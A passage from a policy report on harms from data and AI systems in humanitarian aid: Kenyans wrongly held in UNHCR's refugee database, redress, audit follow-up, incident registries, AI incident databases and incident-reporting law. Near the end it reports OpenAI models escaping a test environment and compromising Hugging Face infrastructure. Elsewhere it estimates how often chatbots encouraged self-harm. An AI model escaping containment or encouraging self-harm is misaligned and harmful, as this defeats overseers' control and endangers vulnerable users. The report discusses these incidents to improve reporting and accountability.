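UNHCR knew about the problem by 2008. In a report from that year, quoted by The Elephant, it said a project in Dadaab had helped to identify more than 10,000 Kenyan citizens, and that their deregistration "will be completed in the following months". Even if UNHCR removed all of them, Kenyans apparently went on registering, because Human Rights Watch's interviewees entered the camps between 1992 and 2016.

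Human Rights Watch and the Kenyan rights group Haki na Sheria put the number of people affected at about 40,000. The government began vetting them in 2015 and started again in 2019. Applicants had to supply documents and the fingerprints of people who vouched for them. Haki na Sheria says some failed because they could not produce their grandparents' identity cards and birth certificates. The commissioner for refugee affairs, Mercy Mwasaru, told Okata that vetting is slow because security and intelligence staff must take part to prevent fraud. The concern about fraud is reasonable, since a foreigner could falsely claim to be a wrongly registered Kenyan, but it does not explain why people who passed vetting still had no cards.

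Sahal Abdi Amin was one of them. His uncle had registered him without his consent when he was eight. In August 2020, Amin received a letter clearing him for removal from the refugee database, but his name stayed there. The vetting left another man worse off. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that he lost his refugee rations after officials established that he was Kenyan, but still had no identity card.

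In August 2021 both men sued the government and UNHCR, together with the Haki na Sheria Initiative and a woman named Deka Muktar Gure. The government replied that the petitioners had caused their own misfortune and that falsely registering as a refugee was a crime. In *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025), the High Court of Kenya judge accepted that people had lied about their status, but said they had done so out of desperation and that nobody could lose citizenship by birth through such a lie. He also said the registration agencies should have checked who was a refugee.

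The judge gave the government 60 days to remove from the refugee database everyone it had already cleared. For people still waiting to be vetted, he ordered the government to revive the vetting committees within 60 days, begin vetting within six months and report back to the court. He refused to declare unvetted people citizens because he had no power to skip the vetting.

The 60 days ended in March 2025. In April 2026 Mwasaru told Okata that the government had removed at least 14,000 people from the database since 2019 and had 26,000 left to remove. At about 2,000 people a year, that would take another 13 years. Haki na Sheria had told the court that officials had already vetted and cleared more than 19,000 people in two counties. Either Mwasaru's count covers fewer places, or thousands of people passed the vetting but stayed in the database.

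Removal from the database does not guarantee a card either. Adan Gure, the man who had hoped to join his wife, said officials vetted him in 2020, promised him a card within three months and removed his name, but he was still waiting in 2026. Officials who counted only database entries would consider his case closed.

To change the practice, officials would have to treat a match as a reason to look at other evidence, such as the parents' identity cards, and not as grounds for automatic refusal. Registration staff would also have to ask about citizenship and warn families how a refugee record could harm a child. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Kenya* (2026) mentions revised procedures for reception and registration, endorsed in September 2025, which could help if they include these steps. But hungry families would still have a reason to register if only refugees could get food. The judge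 thought the problem would not have arisen if the government had provided food, water, shelter and health care to its own citizens.

### What redress people can get

Redress can take several forms, and double-registered Kenyans have had trouble getting any of them.

| Form of redress | What a double-registered Kenyan would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Removal from every copy of the refugee list, and an identity card | Slow vetting, missing family papers and several organisations holding data |
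| Restored aid | Food or welfare payments while she waits | Proof that she is Kenyan can end her rations, and she needs a card to claim state welfare |
| Compensation | Money for lost wages and schooling | The petition did not ask for it, and UNHCR's policy rules it out |
| Apology | An acknowledgement that the agencies should have checked | The government blamed the families in court |

Correcting people's data should be the easiest repair. UNHCR's data policy provides for both correction and deletion, but Human Rights Watch found no procedure by which people could ask UNHCR to remove their profile. The Elephant interviewed more than 50 double-registered people and reported that none had been offered a chance to correct or delete their data before UNHCR shared it.

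UNHCR and the Kenyan government can also each say the other is responsible. In November 2024 Kenya's then commissioner for refugees said the government only processed the data for a third party and that the database was in Hungary. UNHCR says government staff have the access they need to register refugees in Kenya. Their agreement presumably sets out who can delete a record, but UNHCR would not give it to The Elephant without the government's consent, and the government did not reply.

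UNHCR's immunity did not stop the families from winning against the Kenyan government, but UNHCR took no part in the case. The judge ordered the government to make UNHCR remove two of the petitioners from its database, but a Kenyan court cannot enforce such an order against UNHCR unless the agency waives its immunity.

The petitioners also argued that UNHCR had broken its duty by sharing their data without telling them or assessing the risk. The judge rejected this because they had not proved a specific breach precisely enough, not because of immunity. Missing evidence may have contributed. The agreement was secret, and the judge struck out an expert statement from the campaign group Privacy International, which published *Haki na Sheria v. The Attorney General (Kenya)*, because nobody had asked permission to submit it.

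Some refugees in Kenya have the opposite problem, because records wrongly list them as having gone home. According to The Elephant, the government could not issue them exit permits, so countries considering them for resettlement closed their files. Canada told one South Sudanese refugee that he had not provided written evidence from UNHCR or the government that he had not been repatriated, so he needed a letter about the error from one of the organisations responsible for the records. An agency that finds such an error could easily send the letter without waiting for a request.

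Compensation matters most where a correction comes too late. A student at the top of his class could not take up a place to study engineering because he could not get a loan. He was also offered a full scholarship in Turkey, but needed a passport to accept it. An identity card would let him apply again but would not replace the years he lost. Agencies may reasonably worry that they cannot value such losses or afford to pay for them. They could still offer fixed payments for common harms, such as a missed school year, without asking each family to prove what it would have earned.

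### How far agencies carry out audit recommendations

An individual can seldom force a UN agency to change its practice, so change depends largely on auditors. They make recommendations, agree deadlines with managers and record when each recommendation is closed. The table uses figures from OIOS for UNHCR and from WFP's inspector general.

| | UNHCR, June 2023 | UNHCR, June 2024 | UNHCR, June 2025 | WFP, December 2024 | WFP, December 2025 |
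|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 111 | 145 | 137 | 434 | 483 |
| Past the deadline | 85 | 52 | 42 | 129 | 181 |
| Share past the deadline | 77% | 36% | 31% | 30% | 37% |

UNHCR has clearly become more punctual, and it accepted all 109 recommendations that OIOS made in the latest year. WFP closed more items in 2025 than in 2024, but its auditors issued new ones faster, and 88 of the 181 overdue items were high-risk. The two agencies' percentages are not strictly comparable, because longer deadlines are easier to meet.

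These totals cover everything from travel to latrines, and the evidence on data and technology is less complete. UNHCR introduced a new version of its registration database in 2015 and had not assessed its data-protection risks by April 2020, according to UN financial statements quoted by The Elephant. WFP has been even slower with its privacy assessments for SCOPE. In 2025 its auditors rated network security "major improvement needed", the second-lowest grade, but credited managers with progress since a 2022 audit.

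Donors could get better figures for data and technology, because OIOS publishes each audit's implementation rate and updates it quarterly. The entry for its *Audit of the operations in Kenya* (2025) lists nine important recommendations, none of them implemented, although the entry is undated and may be old.

### Whether closing a recommendation lowers the risk

UNHCR's oversight committee warned that delays in closing recommendations "represent unaddressed issues and risks" (UNHCR, 2025). But closing a recommendation does not necessarily remove the risk. A manager can satisfy a recommendation to "strengthen complaint handling" by issuing a guideline, even if staff never read it.

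Combined categories can also make it unclear whether a recommendation was carried out. A United Nations report on UNHCR's 2022 accounts says that 36 of 77 older recommendations (47%) had been "implemented or overtaken by events". That figure could include a recommendation to fix a database whether the office fixed it or closed before doing so.

Later audits provide better evidence. OIOS says its recommendations on UNHCR's field operations often recur, which it takes as a sign of high remaining risk. WFP's inspector general also describes some of the agency's problems as repetitive. A repeated finding suggests that headquarters treated the first case as a local problem and did not check its other offices. It does not prove that the earlier repair failed, because the auditors may have found the same fault in a different country.

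The most direct check is a follow-up audit, in which auditors return to see whether the repair works. WFP's auditors completed two in 2024, on Guinea and Madagascar, and none in 2025, when WFP closed 340 items. In its reply, published by WFP (2026), management assures donors that corrective measures are "actively monitored". Ordinary audits may also revisit old findings, and the audit office had lost staff. Still, revisiting even 17 of the 340 items, chosen at random, would have given donors some idea of how often closed items had been fixed.

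### Reopening decisions after correcting a model

Correcting an AI model changes only its future decisions. If the hypothetical agency that wrongly refused 4,000 of 20,000 households installed a perfect model tomorrow, all 4,000 would still be without cash. To find them, the agency needs to have kept the facts the model used about each household at the time, the model version and cut-off that produced each decision, and a list of all the decisions with a safe way to contact each family.

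Suppose the agency finds that the model undercounted children. The version records show which decisions the faulty model made. Staff run the corrected model on the stored facts, and it accepts 3,500 of the 20,000 refused households. Perhaps 3,000 of these were among the 4,000 wrongly refused, and the other 500 do not qualify. The agency can contact the 3,500 families within days and check them, which is far quicker than visiting all 20,000.

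The rerun misses the other 1,000 wrongly refused families because the stored information about them is wrong. Some may have changed their figures to get past an error message, as applicants in Jordan did. If staff visited a random 200 of the remaining 16,500 refused households, they should find about 12 of these wrongly refused families. The agency would then know that it also has to repair its registration process.

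If the agency had overwritten the old facts, it could not reliably work out what each family was owed in March. The DIIS policy brief *Risks of technology use in humanitarian settings* warns that a system may automate discrimination when nobody can trace how it reached a biased outcome. Stored facts and model versions let the agency find the people whom the corrected model would have treated differently, even though these records do not explain how a complicated model reached its decisions.

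Keeping this information puts households' privacy at risk. A random sample may be enough for interview transcripts, but the agency has to keep the few dozen facts the model used about every refused household, because it does not yet know who was wronged. It can encrypt these facts separately from names and delete them on a fixed date after the period for reopening decisions ends.

The agency also has to correct any copies of the wrong data. In Kenya, refugee records affected people's rations and their identity cards, and correcting one did not correct the other. A wrong AI score can spread in the same way if the agency shares it with other charities. Developers may also train the next model on past decisions. If they leave the 4,000 wrong refusals in the data, the new model may learn to refuse similar families.

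A limited budget makes repair harder. If a programme has a fixed number of places, another poor family received the money that a wrongly refused family should have had. Taking it back would harm them too, so the agency needs a reserve for late payments. Without one, it should at least tell the wrongly refused families that they qualify and put them first when places become free.

### Measuring whether the organisation learned

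An agency can test its repair with three measurements.

| Test | How to measure it | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Check a new random sample as carefully as before the repair | Complaints may fall because people have given up |
| Time to correction | Take the median time from the wrong decision to the actual remedy, such as a payment or an identity card | Leaving out unfinished cases makes the agency look fast |
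| Share reinstated | Divide the number of people put right by the estimated number wrongly refused | Dividing by the number who complained leaves out everyone who stayed silent |

The double-registration case does badly on all three. Kenyans were apparently still being added to the refugee database years after UNHCR reported the problem in 2008. Amin's name was still in it more than four years after his clearance letter. By the commissioner's figures, 35% of those affected had been removed from the register by April 2026, and the share with identity cards must be lower if Gure's experience is at all common.

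Wrongful refusals can continue even if a follow-up sample finds none. If staff visit 200 newly refused households and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1.5%. That would be a great improvement on the original 20%, but among 20,000 refusals it could still leave up to 300 families without aid. A second check a year later would show whether the repair still worked after staff changes and software updates.

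The agency should also publish the share of families reinstated as a range, because the number wrongly refused is an estimate. The original check put that number between about 2,900 and 5,100. If the agency has reinstated 2,500 of these families, it has reached between 49% and 86% of them. It should keep looking for the rest, since about 400 families are still unpaid even if the lower estimate is correct.

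An agency should count a wrongly refused family as reinstated only when the money arrives. WFP's auditors found large backlogs of unresolved complaints in several countries, often with nobody clearly responsible for a case. An agency could give each family a named caseworker, who may close the case only after the family confirms that it has been paid.

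## Sharing incidents between organisations

An agency that has repaired a scoring model and paid the families it wrongly refused has dealt with its own failure. Other agencies may still be using the same model from the same vendor. Unless somebody tells them about the fault, each will have to discover it separately, and its own recipients will be harmed in the meantime.

A shared record can also reveal faults that are too rare for one organisation to notice. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one household in 5,000 because it misreads hyphenated surnames. If ten agencies each screen 5,000 households, each will see about one case, and a clerk will probably blame a typing error. Someone who saw all ten cases together might notice that the surnames were all hyphenated. An eleventh agency could then ask the vendor about the problem before signing a contract.

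Sharing also has risks. A case description can identify the person harmed even if it leaves out her name. An entry about an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look. An organisation that reports honestly may look worse than one that reports nothing, and lose funding. The aid sector already has shared records of sexual abuse and of attacks on its staff. Neither concerns technology, but the people who run them have had years to work on similar problems.

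### Reports of sexual exploitation and abuse

The Harmonised Reporting Scheme collects reports of sexual exploitation, abuse and harassment (SEAH) by people working in aid. CHS Alliance, a membership body for aid standards, began piloting it in 2022 because organisations were recording similar cases in incompatible ways. Participating charities and companies enter their own cases at least twice a year and, to avoid counting a case twice, enter allegations about another organisation only if it is a partner that hasn't joined (CHS Alliance, *SEAH Harmonised Reporting Scheme Frequently Asked Questions*, 2023). By September 2025 the scheme had 100 participants, 60 of them national or local charities (Baldwin, *100 organisations join Harmonised Reporting Scheme*, 2025).

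An entry gives the country, the type of abuse and basic facts such as the victim's age group and the accused person's job, but no names. Staff can leave a field blank and give "risk of identification" as the reason. The central database does not link an entry to the organisation that made it. Participants can see charts of the pooled data but not each other's entries, and the public sees only summaries.

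This anonymity makes the entries hard to check. Each organisation records whether it investigated an allegation and what it concluded, but the 2023 rules include no outside check. An organisation could leave out its worst cases without anyone noticing. CHS Alliance has since added a partial remedy, described in its *Harmonised Reporting Scheme on SEAH Annual Review Report* (2026). Each participant now gets a chart of the countries where it works, showing its own number of reports beside the total from all participants. If a charity has reported nothing from a country where others have reported 30 cases, it has reason to ask whether people there can complain. But only the charity sees this comparison, so it can ignore it.

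The same review added several fields, including the kind of place where the abuse happened, whether a child was born as a result and, in a trial for Ethiopia, the region. Such details help with prevention but make it easier to identify people. In a hypothetical region with 20,000 displaced women and girls, 3% might have a disability. If one in 20 of those gave birth that year and one in ten of those mothers is under 18, an entry with all these facts would fit about three people. CHS Alliance reduces this risk by keeping individual entries private, but that also prevents outside researchers from looking for patterns it has missed.

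CHS Alliance's *SEAH Harmonised Reporting Scheme (HRS) Snapshot* (2026) covers 145 incidents that participants reported between October 2025 and March 2026, half of them against aid recipients and their communities and half against staff. It warns that these figures do not show how common abuse is. The scheme's roughly 100 participants averaged fewer than two reports each in those six months, so the figures probably miss most abuse. They are more useful for showing who commits it. In 2025, outsourced personnel such as volunteers, contractors and partners' staff made up 43% of alleged perpetrators in incidents against communities, the highest share so far. A charity with two or three cases a year could not have seen this pattern in its own files.

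Britain's foreign ministry paid for the scheme's development, and joining is free. CHS Alliance estimates in *Turn SEAH incident reports into collective intelligence for safer aid* that taking part requires about an hour every six months from an organisation that already keeps its own records. In *The Protection from Sexual Exploitation, Abuse, and Harassment Fund* (2026), CHS Alliance asks donors for £7.8 million over three years to continue the work, train investigators and fund other projects. One target is to increase the number of reported incidents to 1,500, so a higher count would be a sign of success.

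Organisations may doubt that donors will see it that way. Elizabeth Pender, an official at the US aid agency USAID, said in CHS Alliance's *Greater transparency on SEAH through harmonised reporting* (2022) that fear of being penalised by donors might partly explain under-reporting. The scheme now lets participants record which donor funded the work where an incident happened, but never shows this to the donor. Donors still get information directly. For example, DG ECHO, the European Commission's humanitarian aid department, requires a yearly report on allegations and asks partners to tell it immediately about especially serious ones. The shared record can therefore protect organisations that report honestly without hiding serious cases from their donors.

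The clearest change so far is that partners no longer have to classify the same cases in two ways, because since 2025 DG ECHO has asked for data that matches the scheme's fields. CHS Alliance has not shown that the scheme has reduced abuse, and it would be hard to show this from a count of reports.

### Attacks on aid workers

The research group Humanitarian Outcomes set up the Aid Worker Security Database in 2005. It covers killings, kidnappings, serious injuries and sexual assaults, with records going back to 1997, and since May 2025 it has also covered detentions. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Database (AWSD) Codebook* (2026) explains how the researchers work. They search news and social media every day and receive reports from aid agencies, security networks and an anonymous online form. Each January they check the previous year's entries with the organisations affected.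 If they can't match an attack to an agency, they look for other evidence, such as photographs or confirmation from partners. Until they finish, they label the entry "pending".

The researchers can do this because they usually know which agency was attacked, but they do not publish its name or the victim's. The public entry gives only a broad category such as "UN" or "NGO", except for the Red Cross, which is named at its own request. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Methodology* says this is meant to encourage agencies to share sensitive information. If an agency considers the location sensitive, the entry can give just the country and region, and sometimes only the month of the attack. This seems better than the complete anonymity of the abuse scheme, provided agencies trust the few people who see the details.

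A second database, described in Insecurity Insight's *The data base*, combines public sources, other databases and confidential reports from agencies. It also records the effect on aid, such as a suspended programme. An equivalent record of a technology failure would include how many families went without food while a registration system was offline.

The American, Canadian and Irish governments funded the Aid Worker Security Database when it went online. It lost its American money when the US government dismantled USAID, and its main publication, Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report 2025* (2025), almost did not appear in a year when attacks reached a new high. Canada and Australia now pay for the database, according to Farge (2026), in *Attacks on aid workers hit record high in 2025, UN says*. A shared registry of technology failures would therefore need funding from more than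 one or two governments.

The UN, governments and journalists regularly cite the database. Its years of reliable figures may have contributed to the UN Security Council's 2024 call for accountability for attacks on aid workers. But the attacks have continued, and Farge reports that 907 aid workers were killed, injured or kidnapped in 2025, up from 833 the year before.

### Why agencies counted harm to staff first

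Humanitarian Outcomes began counting attacks on staff 17 years before CHS Alliance began pooling reports of abuse by staff. There is still no comparable record of the harm technology causes to affected people.

Part of the explanation is that harm to staff is easier to see. An employer has a list of its employees and notices when one does not come back from a field visit, while a wrongly refused ration is much easier to miss. Staff can also sue more easily. In 2015 a court in Oslo found the Norwegian Refugee Council grossly negligent over the kidnapping of its employee Steve Dennis near the Dadaab camps, and awarded him compensation. Kenyans whom officials wrongly treated as refugees in the same camps had to fight for years to get identity cards.

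Blame probably matters more. The attacker is usually an outsider, so an agency that reports an attack does not have to admit a mistake, and may gain sympathy and money for security. An agency that reports a data breach or a faulty scoring model is reporting a failure of its own. The Aid Worker Security Database was set up to study deliberate violence, so it reasonably leaves out road accidents, for which an employer's own driving rules might be at fault. As a result, the best-known count of harm to aid workers mostly covers harm caused by people outside the agencies.

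Data from the abuse scheme also suggests that aid recipients are less able than staff to report abuse themselves. In the latest six months, victims themselves reported 32% of incidents against staff but only 15% of those against aid recipients, or roughly 23 and 11 reports from about 72 incidents in each group. The numbers are small, but the difference fits the evidence from complaint channels in Jordan and Lebanon.

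Aid agencies now share data about abuse their own people committed against aid recipients. They began after the Oxfam scandal, when donors wanted the information and one donor paid for a way to collect it. Donors could do the same for technology incidents.

### UN guidance on data incidents

The UN's humanitarian guidance already recommends something close to this. The Inter-Agency Standing Committee, through which UN agencies and large charities coordinate, issued its *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* in 2021 and revised it in 2023. The guidance treats a data incident as a data-handling event that has caused harm or could cause it, including near misses. It advises organisations to agree procedures for managing incidents and to record the nature, severity and resolution of each one. It also supports common registries, in which organisations working on the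 same crisis would track incidents while protecting confidential details.

Nobody has to follow this advice. A registry for one country would also do little for an agency that uses the same software elsewhere. No sector-wide registry of data incidents appears to exist, at least in public. News of the RedRose, Geneva and Gaza failures reached other organisations through vendors, rivals, leaks and journalists. Some non-profits exchange warnings about cyber-attacks through a membership network called NGO-ISAC, but technical warnings do not record who was harmed or whether anyone remedied the harm.

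A registry could borrow from both existing systems. A small team would know which agency had reported a failure and could ask for evidence, as Humanitarian Outcomes does. The public entry would leave out the agency's name, and donors would promise not to rank grantees by their number of reports. Unlike the existing systems, the registry would have to name the vendor and software version so that other customers could check their own software. If only one agency uses a product, naming the product would identify the agency, so the team could describe the fault in general terms instead.

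The team should hold back entries about security flaws until the flaws are fixed, and warn other customers privately in the meantime. An entry about a model that undercounts children needs less secrecy, because an attacker gains little from knowing about the error.

### Two databases of AI incidents

Public records of AI incidents already exist, but they collect mostly news reports rather than confidential reports from organisations. Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor in May 2026.

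| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in May 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Where they come from | Contributors submit mainly news articles | A news service supplies groups of articles |
| Who selects them | Human editors | Language models |
| Usual counting problem | One entry can cover many separate harms | One event can appear as several entries |

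The OECD monitor lists about six times as many incidents, but its count includes duplicates and general articles about trends. Its software processes articles in four-day windows, so a case that a newspaper returns to months later may get a second entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

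The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same question. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms these entries described, and the estimate ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Nearly all of the estimated harms came from two entries, one of which concerned a company's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. None of the figures 12, 77 or 110,025 is the number of people harmed.

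Very few entries seem to concern humanitarian aid. Besides Takaful, the AI Incident Database lists the chatbot Tessa's bad diet advice and an Australian child-protection worker's use of ChatGPT. These cases are close to aid work, but none happened in a humanitarian programme. Agarwal and Nene found in 2024 that the database had no field for the sector or country affected, so a charity looking for cases like its own would have had to guess which words to search for. They also found that nearly half the incidents in another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, were American.

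Official reporting may not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act provides for companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish those reports.

### Why counts mislead without exposure

Agarwal and Nene counted 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024, more than twice as many as two years earlier. AI use also grew greatly in that time. To tell whether a system has become more dangerous, we also need to know how much it was used, measured in decisions or conversations.

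Suppose an agency's scoring model makes 100,000 decisions in its first year, and 200 people report a wrongful refusal. The next year it makes 300,000 decisions, and there are 400 reports. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 2 per 1,000 decisions to 1.33, so the model appears to have improved.

That conclusion assumes that the same share of the people harmed reported it each year. In symbols, let R be the number of reports, E the exposure, h the rate of harm and q the share of harms that people report:

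$$R = E \times h \times q \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{R}{E \times q}$$

The table assumes that one harmed person in ten reported the problem in the first year, and shows what happens if that share changes.

| | Decisions | Reports | Share of harms reported | People harmed | Harmed per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100,000 | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 20 |
| Second year, same reporting | 300,000 | 400 | 10% | 4,000 | 13.3 |
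| Second year, weaker reporting | 300,000 | 400 | 6.7% | 6,000 | 20 |
| Second year, much weaker reporting | 300,000 | 400 | 5% | 8,000 | 26.7 |

If the share falls from 10% to 6.7%, the improvement disappears, and if it falls to 5%, the model has become a third more harmful. Such a drop is quite plausible. The agency may have expanded into areas where nobody knows about the hotline, or people may have stopped complaining because nothing happened when they complained before.

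A change in who uses the system can also make the overall report rate fall while the rate in one place rises. For example, the model might still make 100,000 decisions in the original camp, where reports have risen from 200 to 300, and another 200,000 in towns, where most cases are simple and there are only 100 reports. The overall rate would have fallen by a third, while the rate in the camp would have risen by half. The agency would miss this if it published only the overall rate.

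Recent reports may also miss harms that come to light only years later, as happened with the Kenyans in the refugee database. Nor does a count of reports reflect severity, since a family that loses one payment and a family that loses a year's food each count as one report. Even if the model has improved, twice as many people were harmed in the second year, and the agency owes all of them a remedy.

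Mengesha and colleagues give a real example with similar proportions. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations seeking support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful responses increased by two-thirds, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

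After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers gave only a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation had fallen. There was a 10% chance that harm per conversation had risen, and in the remaining cases the trend was too close to flat to classify. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of all such conversations by the share of bad responses, so the apparent improvement comes entirely from that share. That share came from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly.

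Changes in definition can distort even a carefully checked count. Humanitarian Outcomes' *Aid Worker Security Report Figures at a glance* (2025) reported 861 victims for 2024, and the 2026 edition reported 1,187 for 2025, an apparent rise of 38%. But the 2025 total included 280 detentions, compared with 45 in the 2024 total. The researchers had started tracking detentions as a separate category only in May 2025. Some of the increase in detentions was real, since the Houthi authorities in Yemen detained dozens of UN staff in 2025. Without detentions, and using the updated figure for 2024, the number of victims rose by 9%. If funding cuts had also reduced the number of aid workers by 10%, the risk to each remaining worker would have risen by about 21%.

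Aid agencies are better placed than the editors of a news database to estimate how often incidents happen, because their systems record every decision. Each participant in a registry could state how many decisions its system had made in the past six months, broken down by place, even if it had no incidents to report. Random checks of refused households would help agencies estimate what share of wrongful refusals lead to complaints. If the checks suggest 4,000 wrongful refusals and 200 of those families complained, the complaint rate is about one in 20, and the agency can use that rate to interpret next year's complaints.

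## Writing an incident procedure for an AI system used in aid

Agency staff can repair a faulty model and warn its other users quickly only if they know beforehand who must do what, and by when. An incident procedure sets this out in writing. Laws on AI incidents include some useful deadlines, but as of December 2026 they leave out most uses of AI in aid, and the humanitarian codes that cover those uses are voluntary.

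### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports from "providers" of high-risk AI systems, meaning whoever develops a system or sells it under their own name. Article 55 requires them from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies that develop frontier models, which are trained with the most computing power.

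| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | The same kinds of incident | "Critical safety incidents", such as deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model | "Critical safety incidents", on similar lines |
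| To whom | The authority in the EU country where it happened | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | Each country decides | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
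| Start | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Can affected people report? | Anyone may complain to a national authority | No special route | Yes | Yes |
| Must anyone tell them? | No | No | No | No |

The EU columns follow *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are not yet in force. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company whose model misjudges welfare claims today therefore probably has no duty to report the errors under Article 73. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on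 AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls this deferral the most significant change. The draft guidance and report form in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still give August 2026 as the start date.

From December 2027 the act will also place duties on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system on them. Anyone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's part in it. A deployer that neglects its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. This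 fine does not cover breaches of Article 73, so the penalty for a provider that fails to report an incident depends on the country. When authorities set a fine, they must consider whether the organisation reported the breach itself.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law and gave the Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. The two laws still have different deadlines, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A member of the public can report an incident by giving its date, a short plain description and the reasons it qualifies, according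 to IRMI, a publisher of insurance information. But only the attorney general, not people harmed by a model, can sue a developer under the act.

Most aid falls outside all of these duties. A report under Article 73 goes to the EU country where the incident happened, so a report about a camp in Jordan has no obvious recipient, even if the charity is based in Berlin. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits, but only if a public authority or someone acting on its behalf uses it. A charity that scored asylum seekers in Greece for state-funded cash, on the Greek government's behalf, would probably come under the EU rules from December 2027, but a charity that distributes its own donors' money may not be covered. UN agencies would invoke their immunity. The American laws cover catastrophes and dangerous loss of control, so wrongly refusing aid to 4,000 households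 would not count, even in California.

### What the humanitarian codes ask

Many charities have adopted the Core Humanitarian Standard, and some pay outside auditors to check that they meet it. The standard commits them to letting people report concerns safely and to dealing with their complaints, but it was not written for AI. The UN system's 2022 principles for the ethical use of AI call for someone to investigate harm that AI causes and act on the findings, but they don't set a deadline or give the people harmed a right to enforce them.

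SAFE AI, the assurance framework funded by the UK government, is much more specific. Version 1.2 came out in August 2026. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI*, the web page of the alliance that maintains the framework, describes three tiers of risk. A model that decides who gets cash belongs in the highest tier, where it is "mandatory" to work with the community on the design and to monitor the system. These requirements apply only to organisations that choose to use the framework. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), the text of version 1.1, states that the framework creates no binding duties and confers no certification.

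Several of its expectations apply directly to incidents. An organisation should give someone inside it clear responsibility for AI risks instead of leaving them to the supplier. Its contracts should let it audit the system during use and after the contract ends. People should know when AI influences a decision about them and how to challenge that decision. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) adds that communities should have the authority to require a system to pause or stop, and that repeated complaints should prompt a formal decision about whether to continue. It also advises using existing complaint channels instead of building separate ones for AI. That is sensible, but the staff who handle complaints then need to be able to recognise a fault in a model.

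There is little public evidence that anyone follows the framework yet. CDAC Network's page lists no organisation that has adopted it, and the independent audits that would show who complies are only planned. This may be because the framework is new, since version 1.1 dates from May 2026. In the foreword, two directors at the UK foreign ministry, which paid for the work, urge other donors to align their expectations with the framework. If donors made it a condition of grants, as SAFE AI's designers hope, much of this advice would become a requirement.

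### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

A legal duty to report covers organisations that wouldn't report voluntarily, but it does not guarantee full reporting. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by academics at the governor's request, warns that organisations under-report even where reporting is mandatory. An organisation can only report incidents it has noticed, and a penalty for late reports gives it a reason to look less carefully. It can also interpret the definition of an incident narrowly. If the test is "serious harm to health", a vendor may decide that a missed cash payment doesn't qualify, even if the family ate less for a month as a result.

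Events in 2026 show that a reporting duty helps but still leaves the regulator much to do. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act covered this incident but may not cover future ones. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission could at least demand answers, whereas the public got nothing comparable from WFP after the Gaza breach.

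Voluntary reports are better suited to near misses and small faults, which no legal threshold would capture. People send them only if they trust whoever receives them. The EU has made a modest attempt to build this trust even in its mandatory scheme. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's form for Article 55 reports makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

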